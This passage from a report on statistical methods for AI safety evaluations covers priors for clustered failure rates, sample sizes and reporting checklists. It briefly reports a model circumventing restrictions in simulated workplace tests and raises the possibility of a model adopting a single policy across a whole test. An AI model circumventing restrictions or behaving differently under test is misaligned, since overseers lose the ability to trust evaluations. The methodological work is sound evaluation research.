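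1/√{(1 − ρ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)²p(1 − p)]}

At ρ = 0 this prior is U-shaped in p, but for larger ρ it is nearly flat. Averaged over ρ from 0 to 1, it gives error rates below 1% a probability of about 1%, compared with 6.4% under Beta(1/2, 1/2). Adding an unknown correlation therefore removes most of the extra weight that the Jeffreys rule gave to low error rates.

The beta-binomial model with unknown ρ appears to have no standard Jeffreys or reference prior, but related models do. *Objective Bayesian meta-analysis based on generalized multivariate random effects model* (2021) derives both kinds for combining the results of several studies. Berger and colleagues give a reference prior for a two-stage binomial model, in which some items pass a first step and some of those pass a second. Under this prior, the two probabilities have independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distributions.

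### How the prior on ρ can decide the result

Published beta-binomial analyses use many different priors for the correlation. One option in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (2015) is a prior on d with density proportional to 1/(1 + d)², which is equivalent to a flat prior on ρ. Zhang and Martinez use Beta(2, 2) for ρ, which favours values near one half. Luettgau and colleagues use an exponential prior with mean 10 for d. In a study of childcare enrolment, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) uses a normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 for log d.

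Bowyer and colleagues use a Gamma(1, 1) prior for d, which is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They tested the resulting credible intervals on simulated evaluations with clustered questions. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small evaluations, as did the methods that ignored the clusters. Of the methods they compared, only the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. Anglin's corrected Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals are frequentist, and the effective-sample-size method behind them dates from 1998, although Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data.

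The simulations favoured the beta-binomial model because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values of d from the same Gamma(1, 1) distribution they used as the prior. Coverage stayed close to ideal when they changed the true accuracies, but they described no test that changed the distribution of d.

The Gamma(1, 1) prior almost rules out weak clustering. The correlation ρ is below 0.1 only if d is above 9, which has a prior probability of e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. The simulations therefore contained almost no suites with weakly related questions. An analyst who uses this prior by default assumes, in effect, that items in a cluster are strongly correlated.

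The table shows what each prior implies for the 500-prompt suite. Every row uses Beta(1/2, 1/2) for p, so only the treatment of the correlation changes.

| Prior for the correlation | Prior probability that ρ < 0.1 | P(p > 2%), version A | P(p > 2%), version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (binomial) | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| log d normal, mean 2, standard deviation 1.5 | 45% | 9% | 8% |
| d exponential, mean 10 | 41% | 12% | 8% |
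| ρ flat | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| ρ ~ Beta(2, 2) | 3% | 34% | 17% |
| d exponential, mean 1 | 0.01% | 53% | 20% |

In version B, every prior that allows for clustering gives an exceedance probability above the 5% tolerance. The choice of prior matters less here because four failures in one template are strong evidence of correlation.

In version A, the estimate depends largely on the prior. Four failures in four different templates suggest that ρ is small, but they don't rule out a value of 0.1 or 0.2. The Gamma(1, 1) prior strongly favors larger values. If ρ were one half, a template that caused one failure would usually cause several, and four templates with a single failure each would imply that many others were risky too. The resulting posterior mean of p is 2.4%, three times the observed rate. A gap that large suggests that the prior conflicts with the data.

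With several of these priors, version A looks worse than version B, although its failures are more spread out. The beta-binomial estimate depends mainly on the number of templates with failures, which is four in version A and one in version B. The clustering in version B makes its 500 prompts less informative, but only one of its 50 templates produced any failures.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a prior for ρ by asking which values would change the decision. With a Jeffreys prior on p, version A stays within the 5% tolerance only if ρ is below about 0.04. To release the model, the developer would need evidence that ρ is that low, for example from earlier models that failed more often on the same templates.

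Another published default prior can fail for rare errors. *A first approach to closeness distributions* (2021) gives each group's rate a Beta(γμ + 1/2, γ(1 − μ) + 1/2) distribution, where μ has the Jeffreys prior and γ, which controls how similar the groups are, has a prior mean of 10. It finds that the results depend little on the prior for γ, as long as that prior has a suitable shape. But because of the 1/2 added to each parameter, the expected failure probability in every template is 4.5% even when μ is zero and γ is 10. Fitting a model with an error rate of 0.8% would require γ to be above 60.

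Bowyer and colleagues fit their beta-binomial model with the same kind of weighted draws they use for paired comparisons. Their prior for the error rate is flat, so only about 200 of the 10,000 draws have an error rate below 2%. The grid in the code above puts more points in the range that matters for a safety test.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

A mixed model describes differences between templates on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of failure in template j are μ + σzⱼ, where zⱼ comes from a standard normal distribution and σ measures how much templates vary. The advantage over the beta-binomial model is that the analyst can add terms for other factors, such as harm category, language or scorer. A hierarchical model arranges these terms in levels, such as templates within categories.

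NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When the statistical model was well specified, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages. Analysts can also use the fitted model to check some of the assumptions behind its narrower intervals.

The mixed models also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question than on the fallacies task, and their results varied more between questions. Repeated answers are therefore more strongly correlated on the table task, so two tasks with the same average score can need different corrections.

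Luettgau and colleagues used their HiBayES framework to analyse GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents with 165 tasks. They ran each task about ten times per configuration, giving 11,650 results from four AI models. On most tasks, an AI model either always succeeded or always failed. A hierarchical beta-binomial model scored better than a similar binomial one on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues therefore recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations.

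Their first example shows how a hierarchical model can change the estimand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. The average over all items is 78%, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains' scores because it weights them equally. Equal weights are sensible for a question about typical domains, but to estimate the error rate in use, the weights should match the mix of requests.

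In the same example, the standard deviation between domains on the log-odds scale has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% probability that it is below 0.2. The two observed domains are 1.8 apart on the same scale. Data from only two domains can't fully overcome such a restrictive prior, so the interval for overall performance is likely to be too narrow if it is applied to new domains.

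Priors like this are even more restrictive when failures are rare. A ρ of 1/3 at an error rate near 0.8%, as in version B, requires a σ between 3 and 4. In the GAIA analysis, Luettgau and colleagues give the variation between tasks a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. That may be reasonable there, because their beta-binomial model has a separate parameter for extra variation. In a plain mixed model for version B, the same prior would give a σ above 3 a probability of about 2 in a billion.

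Software for mixed models also makes it easy to report the wrong rate. Converting μ from log-odds to a probability gives the failure rate of a typical template, but p is the average over all templates. If μ is −9 and σ is 3, the typical template has a failure rate of 0.012%, but the average is 0.56%, because a few bad templates cause most of the failures. The exceedance probability is the fraction of posterior draws of μ and σ for which this average is above the limit.

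For a suite with one level of clustering and few failures, the beta-binomial model is usually enough. Its parameter p is already the average over templates, and the evaluator can do the whole calculation on a grid. A mixed model is worth the extra work when the evaluator has several sources of correlation to separate and enough failures to estimate them.

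## Deciding what a safety result supports and reporting it

A 2% chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit may be acceptable if failures are rude answers, but not if they are instructions for a weapon. The developer should therefore set the acceptable chance before the test, based on the consequences of a wrong decision. This chance and the limit then determine how many prompts the test needs.

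### From the cost of a mistake to the number of prompts

Suppose that releasing a model whose error rate is above the limit costs L times as much as needlessly delaying one whose rate is below it. If R is the exceedance probability, the expected cost of release is R × L and the expected cost of delay is 1 − R, both measured in needless delays. Release is the cheaper choice when

R ≤ 1/(1 + L)

A 5% tolerance implies that a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, and a 1% tolerance implies that it is 99 times as bad. This rule treats every rate above the limit as equally bad. If the damage grows with the number of failures, the developer should average it over the whole posterior instead.

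If the model passes every prompt, the number of prompts needed is approximately

n ≈ D × c/limit

where D is the design effect and c depends on the method and the tolerance. At 5%, c is 1.92 for the Jeffreys prior and 3.00 for the exact bound, which limits the chance that a model at the limit passes. At 1%, the values are 3.32 and 4.61. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed at 5%.

| Limit | Jeffreys, independent prompts | Exact, independent prompts | Jeffreys, design effect 4 | Exact, design effect 4 |
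|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 191 | 299 | 764 | 1,196 |
| 0.1% | 1,920 | 2,995 | 7,680 | 11,980 |
| 0.01% | 19,207 | 29,956 | 76,828 | 119,824 |

A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many prompts, whereas cutting the tolerance from 5% to 1% less than doubles the number.

Multiplying the required number of prompts by the design effect is cautious for a clean run. With ten paraphrases per template and an intraclass correlation ρ of 1/3, the design effect is 4, so each template counts as 2.5 independent prompts. Under the beta-binomial model, however, a clean template counts as about four independent clean prompts. For a 0.1% limit, the exact test then needs 742 templates, or 7,420 prompts, instead of the 11,980 that the design effect gives. Without paraphrases, it would need 2,995 templates with one prompt each. Paraphrasing therefore saves work if templates are hard to write and responses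 are easy to generate and score, provided the evaluator has good evidence for ρ.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. With a 1% limit, a model whose true error rate is 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. If the evaluator runs 773 prompts and allows up to three failures, this model passes 93% of the time, while a model at the limit still passes at most 5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the number of allowed failures before running the test.

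### How far a clean result should shift belief

Small suites are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur quantifies this by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated error rate pᵤ and an acceptable rate r × pᵤ, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio for n independent prompts without a failure is

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − r pᵤ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the posterior odds. The table applies this formula to 520 clean prompts, matching the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%.

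| Elevated and acceptable rates | Λ₀ | Probability of the elevated rate, independent prompts | Same, design effect 4 | Independent clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% | 34% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 48% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 50% | 46,049 |

The reason is the number of failures expected under each hypothesis. In 520 prompts, a 1% rate produces 5.2 failures on average and a 0.5% rate produces 2.6, so a clean run is much less likely at the higher rate. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the expected counts are 0.05 and 0.03, and a clean run is almost certain either way. The column for a design effect of 4 is an approximation that uses the same formula with an effective sample size of 130.

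Kaur also bases the required shift in the odds on how bad each mistake would be. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the odds of the elevated rate must fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, compared with 330 for the Jeffreys calculation at a 1% tolerance. Kaur's test needs more prompts because it has to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate, while the Jeffreys calculation only has to show that the rate is below 1% and uses a prior that favours rates near zero.

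For very rare failures, the required suite may be too large to run. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts cannot even halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such failures. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, and automated testing could raise it, but it is harder to make prompts independent than to produce more of them. The translated HarmBench suite, for example, has more than 216,000 prompts, all derived from 200 originals.

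Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the elevated rate is above 0.13%. This is one of the paper's headline comparisons, and it needs care because the two results support different rates only when the elevated rate is below 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. An elevated rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate. It cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of nearly 7, and a clean run cuts them by a factor of 14.

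Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more data than showing that it meets a limit. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical success rates. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of models with a certain weakness and 10% of models without it. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of the weakness by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% comparison. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of models without the weakness, its failure cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. To measure the 90% rate, an evaluator has to run the campaign against a model known to have the weakness.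 According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

### Default, informative and worst-case priors

The main argument for using a default prior in a safety decision is that everyone can use the same one. Two developers with the same counts and the same test design get the same exceedance probability, and neither can improve its result by being more optimistic about its own model. Regulators in other fields already accept this approach. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior for failure probabilities.

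They still object to choosing any complete distribution for convenience, because it adds assumptions that the assessor can't justify and that can determine the outcome when failures are rare.

An informative prior includes evidence that a default prior leaves out, but giving old results full weight can hide clear signs of a regression. Suppose the previous version of a model failed on 3 of 2,000 independent prompts, and the new version failed on 10 of 300 from the same population, an observed rate of 3.3%. With full weight on the old results, the prior for the new version would be Beta(3.5, 1997.5), and the analyst would put only about a 1% probability on its true failure rate being above 1%. Counting each old result as a tenth of a result changes the prior to Beta(0.8, 200.2) and raises that probability to 98%.

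New model versions are sometimes worse than their predecessors. In tests of single harmful requests without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5 and 94.67% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. The error rate rose from 2.9% to 5.3%. A developer who uses an informative prior should state how much the prior discounts the old results and explain why those results are relevant.

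Conservative Bayesian inference uses a worst-case prior instead. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. Their assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate of any real system.

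For a clean run, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, so the good models are as bad as the stated beliefs allow and the bad models are as hard to detect as possible. The posterior odds that the rate exceeds the limit are then

[(1 − θ)/θ] × [(1 − limit)/(1 − ε)]ⁿ

The table compares this prior with the others for a 1% limit. The worst-case rows use a goal of 0.1% and a floor of 0.001%.

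| Prior | P(p > 1%) after 0 failures in 300 | P(p > 1%) after 1 failure in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 4.9% | 19.6% |
| Jeffreys | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Previous version, results counted at one tenth | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Worst case, 90% sure of meeting the goal | 0.7% | 85% |
| Worst case, 50% sure of meeting the goal | 6.2% | 98% |

A worst-case prior can thus be more favourable than the Jeffreys prior, because a 90% belief that the model meets a strict goal is valuable information. In the original example, the claim is that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet a goal 100 times stricter needs 69 million miles without a fatality to support the claim. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million for a standard confidence bound.

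The large jump after a single failure comes from the floor. The worst prior now puts the good models at 0.001%, where a failure in 300 prompts is very unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence of a bad model. Raising the floor to 0.05% reduces the 85% to 11%. An assessor using this method therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the goal. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is worst for one measure, such as the exceedance probability, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate.

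They extend the method to a new version of a system. With the same 1% limit and 0.1% goal, an assessor who is 90% sure that the old version meets the goal needs 83 clean prompts to bring its exceedance probability below 5%. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, their formula requires another 24 clean prompts on the new version. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it requires 218, more than the old version needed, because good results from the old version are weak evidence about a new one that may be worse.

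For published results, a default prior is the best common standard because readers can reproduce the calculation and compare models. If a release could cause severe harm, the developer should add a worst-case calculation, because the default prior gives extra weight to low error rates, which is hard to defend when the stakes are that high. An informative prior can support the release decision, but it should not be the only reason a model passes.

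### Doubts about independence

All these priors concern the error rate, but the assessor may also doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the worst-case method to this doubt. In their model, λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure, and the probability of n clean tests is

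(1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean run is 1 − p however long the run is.

Salako and Zhao's example uses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors applied to a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The assessor gives positive and negative correlation a 5% probability each. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall always happens eventually if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. A very long clean run becomes better evidence that the tests are too easy, or that the scorer misses failures, than that the system is reliable. Doubts about negative correlation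 made no visible difference.

Even a small doubt about independence has a large effect with the Jeffreys prior. Before the test, with a 5% chance that the prompts are positively correlated, the formula gives a worst-case probability of 94% that the error rate exceeds a 1% limit. This falls to about 54% after 90 clean prompts but rises to 60% after 300, compared with 1.4% after 300 if the prompts are certainly independent. Much of the increase comes from the Jeffreys prior itself, which puts 94% of its probability above 1%. Even if the chance of correlation is 5% at every error rate, instead of being concentrated where it raises the result most, the probability after 300 clean prompts is 40%.

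These figures assume perfect correlation across the whole suite. That is an extreme case, but a model that adopts a single policy for the whole test could come close to it.

### What developers publish

Readers can do few of these calculations from published documents. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine technical reports and model cards that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one endpoint had exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents described how the results were correlated.

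Two system cards from September 2026 show some progress in reporting intervals but leave similar gaps. Anthropic's tables of harmful-request results give percentages, most with a ± figure, but no counts, and the captions don't define the ±. For example, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm. That margin corresponds to about 47 independent conversations if the ± is a 95% normal interval, or about 12 if it is one standard error.

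The same problem affects comparisons between models. On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%). If both margins are from 95% normal intervals, they correspond to about 3,600 and 53,000 independent responses. The table doesn't show whether Opus 5 faced more prompts or more repeats of the same ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels the intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts as 95% confidence intervals. But its table of harmful actions in simulated workplaces has no counts or intervals, and lists several rates of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the rates are rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% could mean no failures or a failure rate of up to 0.05%.

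The rounded rates give a rough minimum for the number of runs. Under the default settings, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of cases. If this is a simple proportion, there were more than 400 runs, because one failure in 400 would be 0.25%, which rounds to 0.3%. If Astra had no failures in at least as many independent runs, the exact 95% upper bound on its rate is at most 0.75%. With a design effect of 4, the bound could be about 3%. Readers would not have to guess if the counts and the number of distinct scenarios were published.

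OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions doesn't establish that the model will obey them elsewhere, and that the error rates on its most difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Both warnings are correct, but OpenAI could also show how much the clean results do establish by reporting an upper bound on the failure rate.

Official guidance covers only part of the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published best practices in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

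In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guideline that covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's suggestion that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items. The comment also asks for the variation between repeated runs of each task and the severity of failures. If the published results also identified each item's template, readers could estimate ρ themselves.

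### A reporting checklist

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 fields. For clustered prompts, the template includes both the exact interval on the original counts and an interval from a model of the correlation, such as the beta-binomial.

The checklist below is shorter and follows the order of the work. It ends with a statement that a decision-maker can use. For version B of the 500-prompt suite, the statement could read: "The model failed on 4 of 500 prompts, and all 4 failures came from one of the 50 templates. Allowing for correlation, the probability that the model's error rate exceeds 2% is between 8% and 20%. This is above the 5% tolerance, so the result does not support release."

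| What to report | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| The population of requests and the rule for scoring a failure | The error rate describes different requests, or a different kind of failure, from the ones that matter |
| The limit, tolerance, method and prior, with the date they were fixed | The developer chose the standard after seeing the count |
| The trial unit (prompt, response, scenario or campaign), with exact failures and trials in that unit | The rate mixes two units, or "0.0%" comes from very few trials |
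| The stopping rule and every run, including discarded ones | Testing stopped at a convenient moment, or the developer published only the best run |
| The number of templates, repeats per prompt and failures in each template | Related prompts make the interval too narrow |
| The value or range of ρ, its source and the effective sample size | The decision depends on an unsupported assumption of independence |
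| The type and level of every interval | Readers mistake one standard error for a 95% interval |
| The exceedance probability under at least one other reasonable prior | The prior, not the data, decides the result |
| The scorer's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human-graded responses behind each | False alarms or missed failures distort the count |
| Results with a second scorer and with prompts that do not resemble a test | A shared cause affects the whole run |
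| For attacks, the success rate against a model known to have the weakness | The attack was too weak to find the failure |
| The claim that the result supports, in one sentence with its limit and probability | Readers take "no failures observed" to mean that the model is safe |
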